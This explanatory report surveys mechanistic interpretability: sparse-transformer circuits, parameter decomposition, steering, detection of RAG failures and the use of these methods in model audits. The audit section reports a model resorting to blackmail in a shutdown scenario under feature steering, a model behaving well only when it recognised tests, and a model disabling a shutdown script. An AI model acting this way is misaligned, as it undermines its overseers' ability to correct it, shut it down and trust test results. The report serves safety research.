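To find circuits, Leo Gao and his colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. Like Csordás and colleagues, they trained a mask for each task, but their mask keeps or removes nodes instead of weights. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They fixed each removed node at its average activation over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15,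 which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

### Closing a quotation mark and counting brackets

In one task, a Python string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. The first detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the second has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. The first neuron then determines where a later attention head attends, and the second determines what that head copies.

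Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that the prompt has ten tokens, and that the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and every other token a score of 0:

| Token | Attention score | Share of attention | Value if double | Value if single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening mark | 5 | 94% | 1 | −1 |
| Nine other tokens | 0 each | 6% in total | 0 | 0 |

The head therefore writes 0.94 or −0.94 at the end of the prompt. A positive number raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative number raises the score of a single one.

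The two neurons and the two attention channels that do this have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by reading the weights, without prompts designed for the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and a head that attends equally to every token averages this signal over the text so far. A second head produces an output only if the average is high enough, and this output makes two closing brackets more likely.

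Because the model counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, the result depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the team tested the whole model, without any pruning, on long nested lists, the model often closed only one bracket. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list made it close two. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models.

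This circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left out further components with another 1,217 edges. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They examined only three circuits this closely. These were chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day.

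### Circuit size, ability and cost

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary model that predicted Python code just as well. Removing a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, because it has more ways to arrange those weights. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

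Computation is a bigger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix do little to speed them up. Better software would help, but the team does not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

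They therefore want to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other at every layer. They then changed a coordinate of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

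### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A replication in early 2026 supported the main result but cast doubt on the pruning. The researcher trained sparse models on simple English stories and found that their circuits looked interpretable and were usually smaller than an ordinary model's. But pruning could also produce a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for predicting the correct pronouns. Lepori and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when masking produced useful subnetworks in untrained models.

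Pruned circuits for real tasks could also misrepresent the full model. One attention head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the person's name in the full model, but equally to every token in the circuit. It still worked there only because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Some nodes even changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and female names in the circuit.

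The clearest test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person. If one person is a man and the other a woman, a circuit can find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The researcher pruned one model 100 times using only these mixed-gender sentences, then tested the successful circuits on sentences about two men or two women. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they were almost always wrong on those sentences.

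These results don't apply directly to the circuits for Python. In the replication, the researcher replaced removed nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but conceded that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Normalisation, which accounts for some self-repair, may also have helped the pruned circuits by amplifying whatever remained. Holding the scaling fixed made the circuits larger but improved their performance on new sentences in only one of two models.

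Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter standard, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node be able to take any value it has on ordinary text. They argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should usually do harm. The nonsense task suggests that a search can find exceptions, at least when zeros are used instead of averages. The bracket-counting circuit has stronger support than its pruned score, because researchers used it to predict mistakes that the full model then made.

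Explaining weights without pruning for a task also avoids the problem. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a language-model pipeline that writes a short explanation of when a single weight matters and tests it on new text from the full training distribution. The pipeline succeeded for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary ones. Most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models, and knowing when a weight matters does not fully explain what it computes together with other weights.

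### Dividing the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model as it is and rewrites its weights as a sum of parts. The parts should meet four conditions:

- they add up to the original weights
- only a few of them matter for any one input
- the rest can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output
- each part is as simple as possible

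A matrix with four weights is enough to show what this means:

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

For an input (a, b), it gives the output (a + b, a − b). These are the two mixed neurons from the earlier example of modules that are not made of neurons. One way to divide W is by columns:

A = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and B = [[0, 1], [0, −1]]

A reads only a and adds it to both outputs. B reads only b, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Each part has rank one, meaning that it reads a single direction of the input and writes to a single direction of the output. For the input (1, 0), A gives the full output, (1, 1), and B gives (0, 0). Removing some or all of B doesn't change the output, so only A matters for this input, although both neurons are active.

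Dividing W by rows also gives two rank-one parts that add up to W:

C = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and D = [[0, 0], [1, −1]]

| Input | Output of W | From A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

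If a and b rarely occur together, as in the first two rows, dividing by columns is better because each input needs only one part. If the network mostly receives inputs like those in the last two rows, dividing by rows is better. The best division therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

The third condition rules out parts that only seem unnecessary. Suppose someone adds two more parts to the division by columns, a second copy of A and its negative, −A. All four parts still add up to W. For the input (1, 0), removing everything except the original A gives the right answer, so the other three seem unnecessary. But removing only −A leaves two copies of A and gives (2, 2). Without this condition, a decomposition could contain a separate part for every input, like a lookup table, plus one more to make the parts add up to W, and it would reproduce every output while revealing nothing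 about how the network works.

### From attributions to an adversary

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe the method's drawbacks in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every part was as large as the whole model, so 100 parts took 100 times as much memory. The method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for each input, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts to use for each input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings.

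The stochastic method splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, called subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one part needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can also separate computations in superposition.

A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If subcomponent c writes to direction u and reads from direction v, the method replaces each matrix with:

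W′ = sum of m × u vᵀ over all subcomponents, where m is a random number between c's importance and 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from fully off to fully on. Training penalises both high importance and any difference between the altered model's output and the original's. Doing well on both requires giving low importance to the subcomponents that can be removed.

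Christensen and Smith (2025) extended this to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a toy model with two attention layers, they recovered the two steps of an induction head. Each matrix that determines attention needed only one subcomponent, but the second layer needed 11 to carry the identity of the copied token, which could be any of 128. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two of the directions they found for one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other athlete. With so few examples, a decomposition can introduce new computations into parts of the model that the examples don't use, so they had to change how the decomposition was trained to discourage this.

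Random removal can miss rare but damaging combinations. Suppose the output fails only when ten particular subcomponents, each with an importance of 0, are all below half strength. A random draw will produce this combination about once in 1,024 attempts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversarial search for the permitted removals that do the most damage. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importance to withstand those removals.

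Lucius Bushnaq and his colleagues also added a penalty to make subcomponents simpler, because even a rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent matters fully for N tokens, the penalty is proportional to N × log₂(1 + N), which is about 666 for 100 tokens. For two subcomponents that each matter fully for 50 of those tokens, the total is about 567, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

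### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) mattered for a given token.

To test the decomposition, the researchers measured how well the model predicted new text with different subcomponents switched on. They compared each resulting loss with the original model's loss during training, so a figure of 27% means that the original had reached the same loss 27% of the way through training.

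| What remains switched on | Loss | Equivalent stage of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increases in loss look small, but the later stages of training also improve the loss only slightly, so the subcomponents judged unimportant contain a good deal of what the model learned.

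The adversary exposed a more serious weakness. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents are therefore essential. The researchers would like a more robust decomposition but don't know how much robustness is enough. They doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough adversary can exploit tiny random effects that would never matter in practice.

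They also compared the method with transcoders, the networks that replace MLP layers in attribution graphs. When they replaced all four MLP layers, the decomposition predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, however they counted the parts. This comparison favoured the decomposition because they had trained it to reproduce the model's final output, while standard transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's activity. The advantage disappeared when both had the same training goal, although the transcoders did worse when tested on a goal they had not been trained for.

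The researchers tested interpretability by asking a language model to identify which of several texts did not activate a given subcomponent or transcoder feature. Subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The decomposition had a clearer advantage when they increased its capacity. Larger transcoders tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones, and the number of features in use grew roughly in line with transcoder size. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when capacity grew eightfold.

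### Attention that several heads share

The attention heads in a layer can share a computation, although researchers usually treat each head as a unit. A subcomponent can span every head in a layer because the query, key, value and output matrices each contain the weights of all the heads. Bushnaq and colleagues write a head's attention score as a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Kamath and colleagues had similarly divided scores among pairs of features.

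One head in the model's second layer directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. In the decomposition, this behaviour depends mainly on one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which matter for over 96% of tokens. The same pair increases attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference.

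The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to phrase boundaries, at distances that vary between heads. A single head therefore takes part in several behaviours, each of which can involve most of the heads in a layer.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here". A query affects attention only when it matches a key, and the two key subcomponents that best match this one respond to those words. The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query subcomponent is also active on many verbs for which the model doesn't need it, so activity alone is a poor guide to what a subcomponent does.

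### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. First they searched for a small set that was enough to produce it with all the others turned off, which is how researchers usually prune circuits. Then they required the set to produce it under both random and adversarial removals of the others.

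| Circuit | Probability of "her" with everything else off | Probability of "her" after adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One begins at "princess", and the last attention layer carries information about the word's gender to "lost". The other begins at "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow a verb. Removing the attention subcomponent that delivers the gender information changed the full model's top prediction to "his", so the full model does use this pathway.

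But the six subcomponents are far from the whole explanation. They make the answer more likely than the full model does, partly because removing everything else also removes pathways that favour other words. The larger circuit contains many more of the subcomponents involved, although the researchers traced only its strongest pathways and it is not completely robust either. This supports the main criticism of pruned sparse circuits, because the small, readable circuit here also gave the right answer while omitting most of the computation. Other circuit searches probably have the same problem if they test only what happens when everything outside the circuit is removed.

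The circuit for a second prompt, about a prince who lost "his" crown, had 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95 also appeared in the princess circuit at the same positions in the sentence, including those that promote pronouns after "lost". When the researchers ran the princess prompt using only a six-part circuit for "his", the model output "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts this.

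The model used 158 subcomponents to close the angle bracket after "< u , v". Attention in the second layer carries information about the open bracket forward, partly through the general previous-token behaviour. This information helps trigger a more specific search for opening brackets in the third layer. When the researchers removed the third layer's attention output at the final token, the probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.02, but the probability of a round closing bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but favoured the wrong kind.

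These circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but they don't give the full calculation. The researchers estimated the influences from gradients, which can be misleading, and they have only begun to study how subcomponents interact inside MLP neurons. They also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Their model is tiny by current standards, and they have not shown that the method works on larger ones. However, they changed one of the model's behaviours by editing a single subcomponent by hand.

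### What each approach assumes about modularity

Sparse training assumes that a network can still learn a task with few connections, and that this restriction will make it keep separate computations apart. It doesn't require ordinary networks to be modular. If either assumption is wrong for some task, the model should become less accurate or need larger circuits. Even when the method works, the circuit found is the sparse model's, and an ordinary model might solve the task differently. The shared failure on long lists is evidence that the two kinds of model can use similar methods, but it comes from only one task.

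Parameter decomposition assumes that an ordinary model is already modular, in the sense that it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If it did, there would be no separate parts to find. Bushnaq and colleagues don't assume that the parts line up with neurons or heads, or that the wiring falls into clusters. The modularity they assume is closer to functional modularity, with subcomponents in place of neurons or regions.

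A decomposition can also provide evidence against this assumption. If a model used most of its mechanisms all the time, no decomposition would reproduce its behaviour with only a few parts per input. The decomposition uses only about 2% of its subcomponents for each token, which is encouraging, but those subcomponents alone predict text no better than the original model did about an eighth of the way through its training. Some of this gap may come from flaws in the method, and some from computation that doesn't divide so neatly.

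## What knowledge of circuits and modules has made possible

An incomplete account of a network can still be useful if it helps people change the network, predict its behaviour or notice its mistakes. Researchers have begun to test whether knowledge of circuits helps with these tasks, sometimes by comparing circuit-based methods with simpler ones.

### Editing a model by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition of a small language model to change how it completes emoticons, such as the surprised face ":o". They wanted the model to predict "o" after the first character of any emoticon, but not after every colon, because colons also appear in ordinary text.

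The third of the model's four layers has six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers chose one of the six, kept the direction it reads, and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of "o". They left all the other subcomponents unchanged. Suppose the subcomponent's reading is 2 at the colon of an emoticon and 0 at the colon in "10:30", and the new direction adds 3 to the score of "o" for each unit. The edit then adds 6 to the score in the emoticon and nothing in the time.

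The researchers measured side effects by calculating how far the edited model's predictions had moved from the original's, first for the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon character, and then for all tokens in a sample of the whole dataset where the subcomponent doesn't matter. For comparison, they changed the same weight matrix with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method that trains a small addition to a model's existing weights.

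At a given probability of "o", LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and across the dataset. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across the dataset. The researchers had used the subcomponent to select LoRA's training examples, so LoRA also benefited from the decomposition. They also measured success only where the subcomponent was active, so any emoticons the subcomponent missed didn't affect either method's results.

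Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They suggest that editing by hand could be useful when labelled examples are hard to obtain or when people need to understand the edit. The experiment shows that their description of the subcomponent was accurate enough to guide a change, but not that editing by hand is better than ordinary training.

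### Predicting which features will steer a model

Steering means strengthening or suppressing a feature while a model runs to change the model's behaviour. Researchers usually choose features by looking at the texts that activate them and the output tokens they directly promote, but two features can look alike in both respects and have different effects.

Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, May 2026). Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The effects differed because the two features influenced different later features. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", and the second to features for writing colours as codes in software.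 The researchers therefore predicted that the second would matter if they asked for green's hex code, and suppressing it did change the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. Without this adjustment, a strong connection could rank highly even if its two features rarely occurred in the same text and it therefore had little effect.

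To test the idea more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. They scored each ranking as:

normalised rank = (position of the effective feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

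A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 would put the effective feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for a score of 0.457 and 3 for guessing, so the connections help only modestly. The researchers had chosen features that the standard descriptions could not easily tell apart, which put those descriptions at a disadvantage, and ten groups are too few to measure the improvement reliably. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

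### Detecting wrong answers from the shape of a graph

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents from a search. It sometimes answers incorrectly even when the documents contain the right answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution graphs reveal these failures. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) had already proposed using the structure of such graphs to classify individual reasoning steps as correct or incorrect.

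Kai Guo and his colleagues used three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, they collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct, using another language model to judge which were correct. They built an attribution graph for each answer and merged the features at each token, so the graph showed how strongly tokens influenced one another.

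The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths, more connections, and fewer groups of three tokens with no links among them. Their influence was also less concentrated on a single token. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model combined evidence from several places instead of relying on a superficial match between the question and a document.

They then trained a classifier on half the graphs from each set and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than that of their only baseline, which compared the probabilities Llama gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

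This is a weak baseline, because the classifier learned from hundreds of labelled answers and the yes-or-no question used none. A classifier trained on the model's activations, or even on the length of its answers, would have been a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues call the incorrect answers "unfaithful", but their labels don't show whether the model used the documents. A model that ignored the documents and answered correctly from memory would be labelled faithful.

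The researchers also used their findings to change the model's behaviour. They gave it 667 questions with a mix of helpful and unhelpful passages. When the model answered correctly, its early layers tended to pass more information among the words of the question. They therefore multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 in these layers and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the model's answer by 1.5.

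These changes raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. In one case, the model had said that the documents didn't mention when Allied troops landed in a region bordering the Sahel. After the change, it connected the region to North Africa and gave the correct date. However, the researchers had found the pattern in 667 questions that were built in the same way as the test questions and were apparently the same ones, so the gain might be smaller on new questions. They also didn't compare the method with a simpler way of emphasising the question, such as repeating it in the prompt.

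### Use in audits of deployed models

AI companies check whether a model behaves in dangerous or deceptive ways before releasing it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the company tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in this assessment, including attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles.

The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers use circuit analysis in such work. They usually start with transcripts in which a model has behaved worryingly, and look for important features that were active at the time. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts, or build attribution graphs to investigate what produced the behaviour. Choosing the features is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations,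 many of which concern grammar or particular words. For Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant features.

In an auditing example from Goel and her colleagues' note, connections added something that other descriptions had missed. The example uses a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know whether strengthening any of them would lead the model to blackmail the person.

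The desperation features activated on similar texts and promoted similar tokens, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation. The others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening the first feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The auditors could therefore use the connections to choose which feature to monitor. There were only a few candidates, so they could also have found it by strengthening each one. The method would save more work with many candidates. The experiment doesn't show that this feature would cause blackmail without artificial strengthening.

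Interpretability made a clearer difference in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the method was simpler than circuit analysis. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, describes the case. Sonnet's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team could therefore correct a misleading result from behavioural tests without knowing the circuit that used the direction. According to the DeepMind team, sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

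### Whether to aim for complete understanding

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks when partial methods are already useful. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should expect the attempt to fail. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule.

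Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights can take up terabytes, and if a short explanation could capture everything it does, a much simpler model could probably do the same job. The explanation will tend to leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

The modular addition network fits this argument because researchers could explain it almost completely, but adding two numbers doesn't require a neural network. The argument is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which might need to cover only a small part of the model.

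Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how the neurons produce them. The later Sonnet audit counts against their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", but it also supports their alternative, because subtracting a direction is close to the approach they recommend.

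The DeepMind team changed its position and reached a less sweeping conclusion. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he had given up that hope and thought interpretability should be combined with other safety methods.

The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features. It later concluded that these measurements showed little about whether the features were useful. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

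The team now recommends judging methods by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks where success would indicate progress towards a real safety goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. It always complied once they told it that shutting down took priority, so they didn't need to examine its internal workings.

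This approach still includes work on circuits. The team says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for researchers who already have the transcoders to make them, and that some people should continue with more ambitious work. But it wants stronger justification for studying very small models such as GPT-2 small, where researchers have traced many of the best-known circuits, because the findings may not apply to current systems.

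Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks such a direct view matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were hiding its aims. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will make it fail.

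Gao agrees that researchers need ways to measure progress, but thinks they already have them. They can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, and then make the test stricter. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. He notes that the indirect-object circuit contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that this isn't a direct comparison, because his team trained new models to be easier to understand.

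His immediate aim is also more limited than fully explaining a frontier model. When Gao and colleagues released their work in November 2025, he wrote that he hoped to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, that could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

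One reply to Gao's post argues that answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. The commenter was once more optimistic about getting good but imperfect evidence, but says that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even this hard in practice. Another reply defends Gao's aim because simpler methods may stop working once developers rely on them. If developers repeatedly select or train models to avoid triggering a detector, they may end up with models that still have the problem but no longer trigger it. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead, although nobody has yet shown this in a frontier model.
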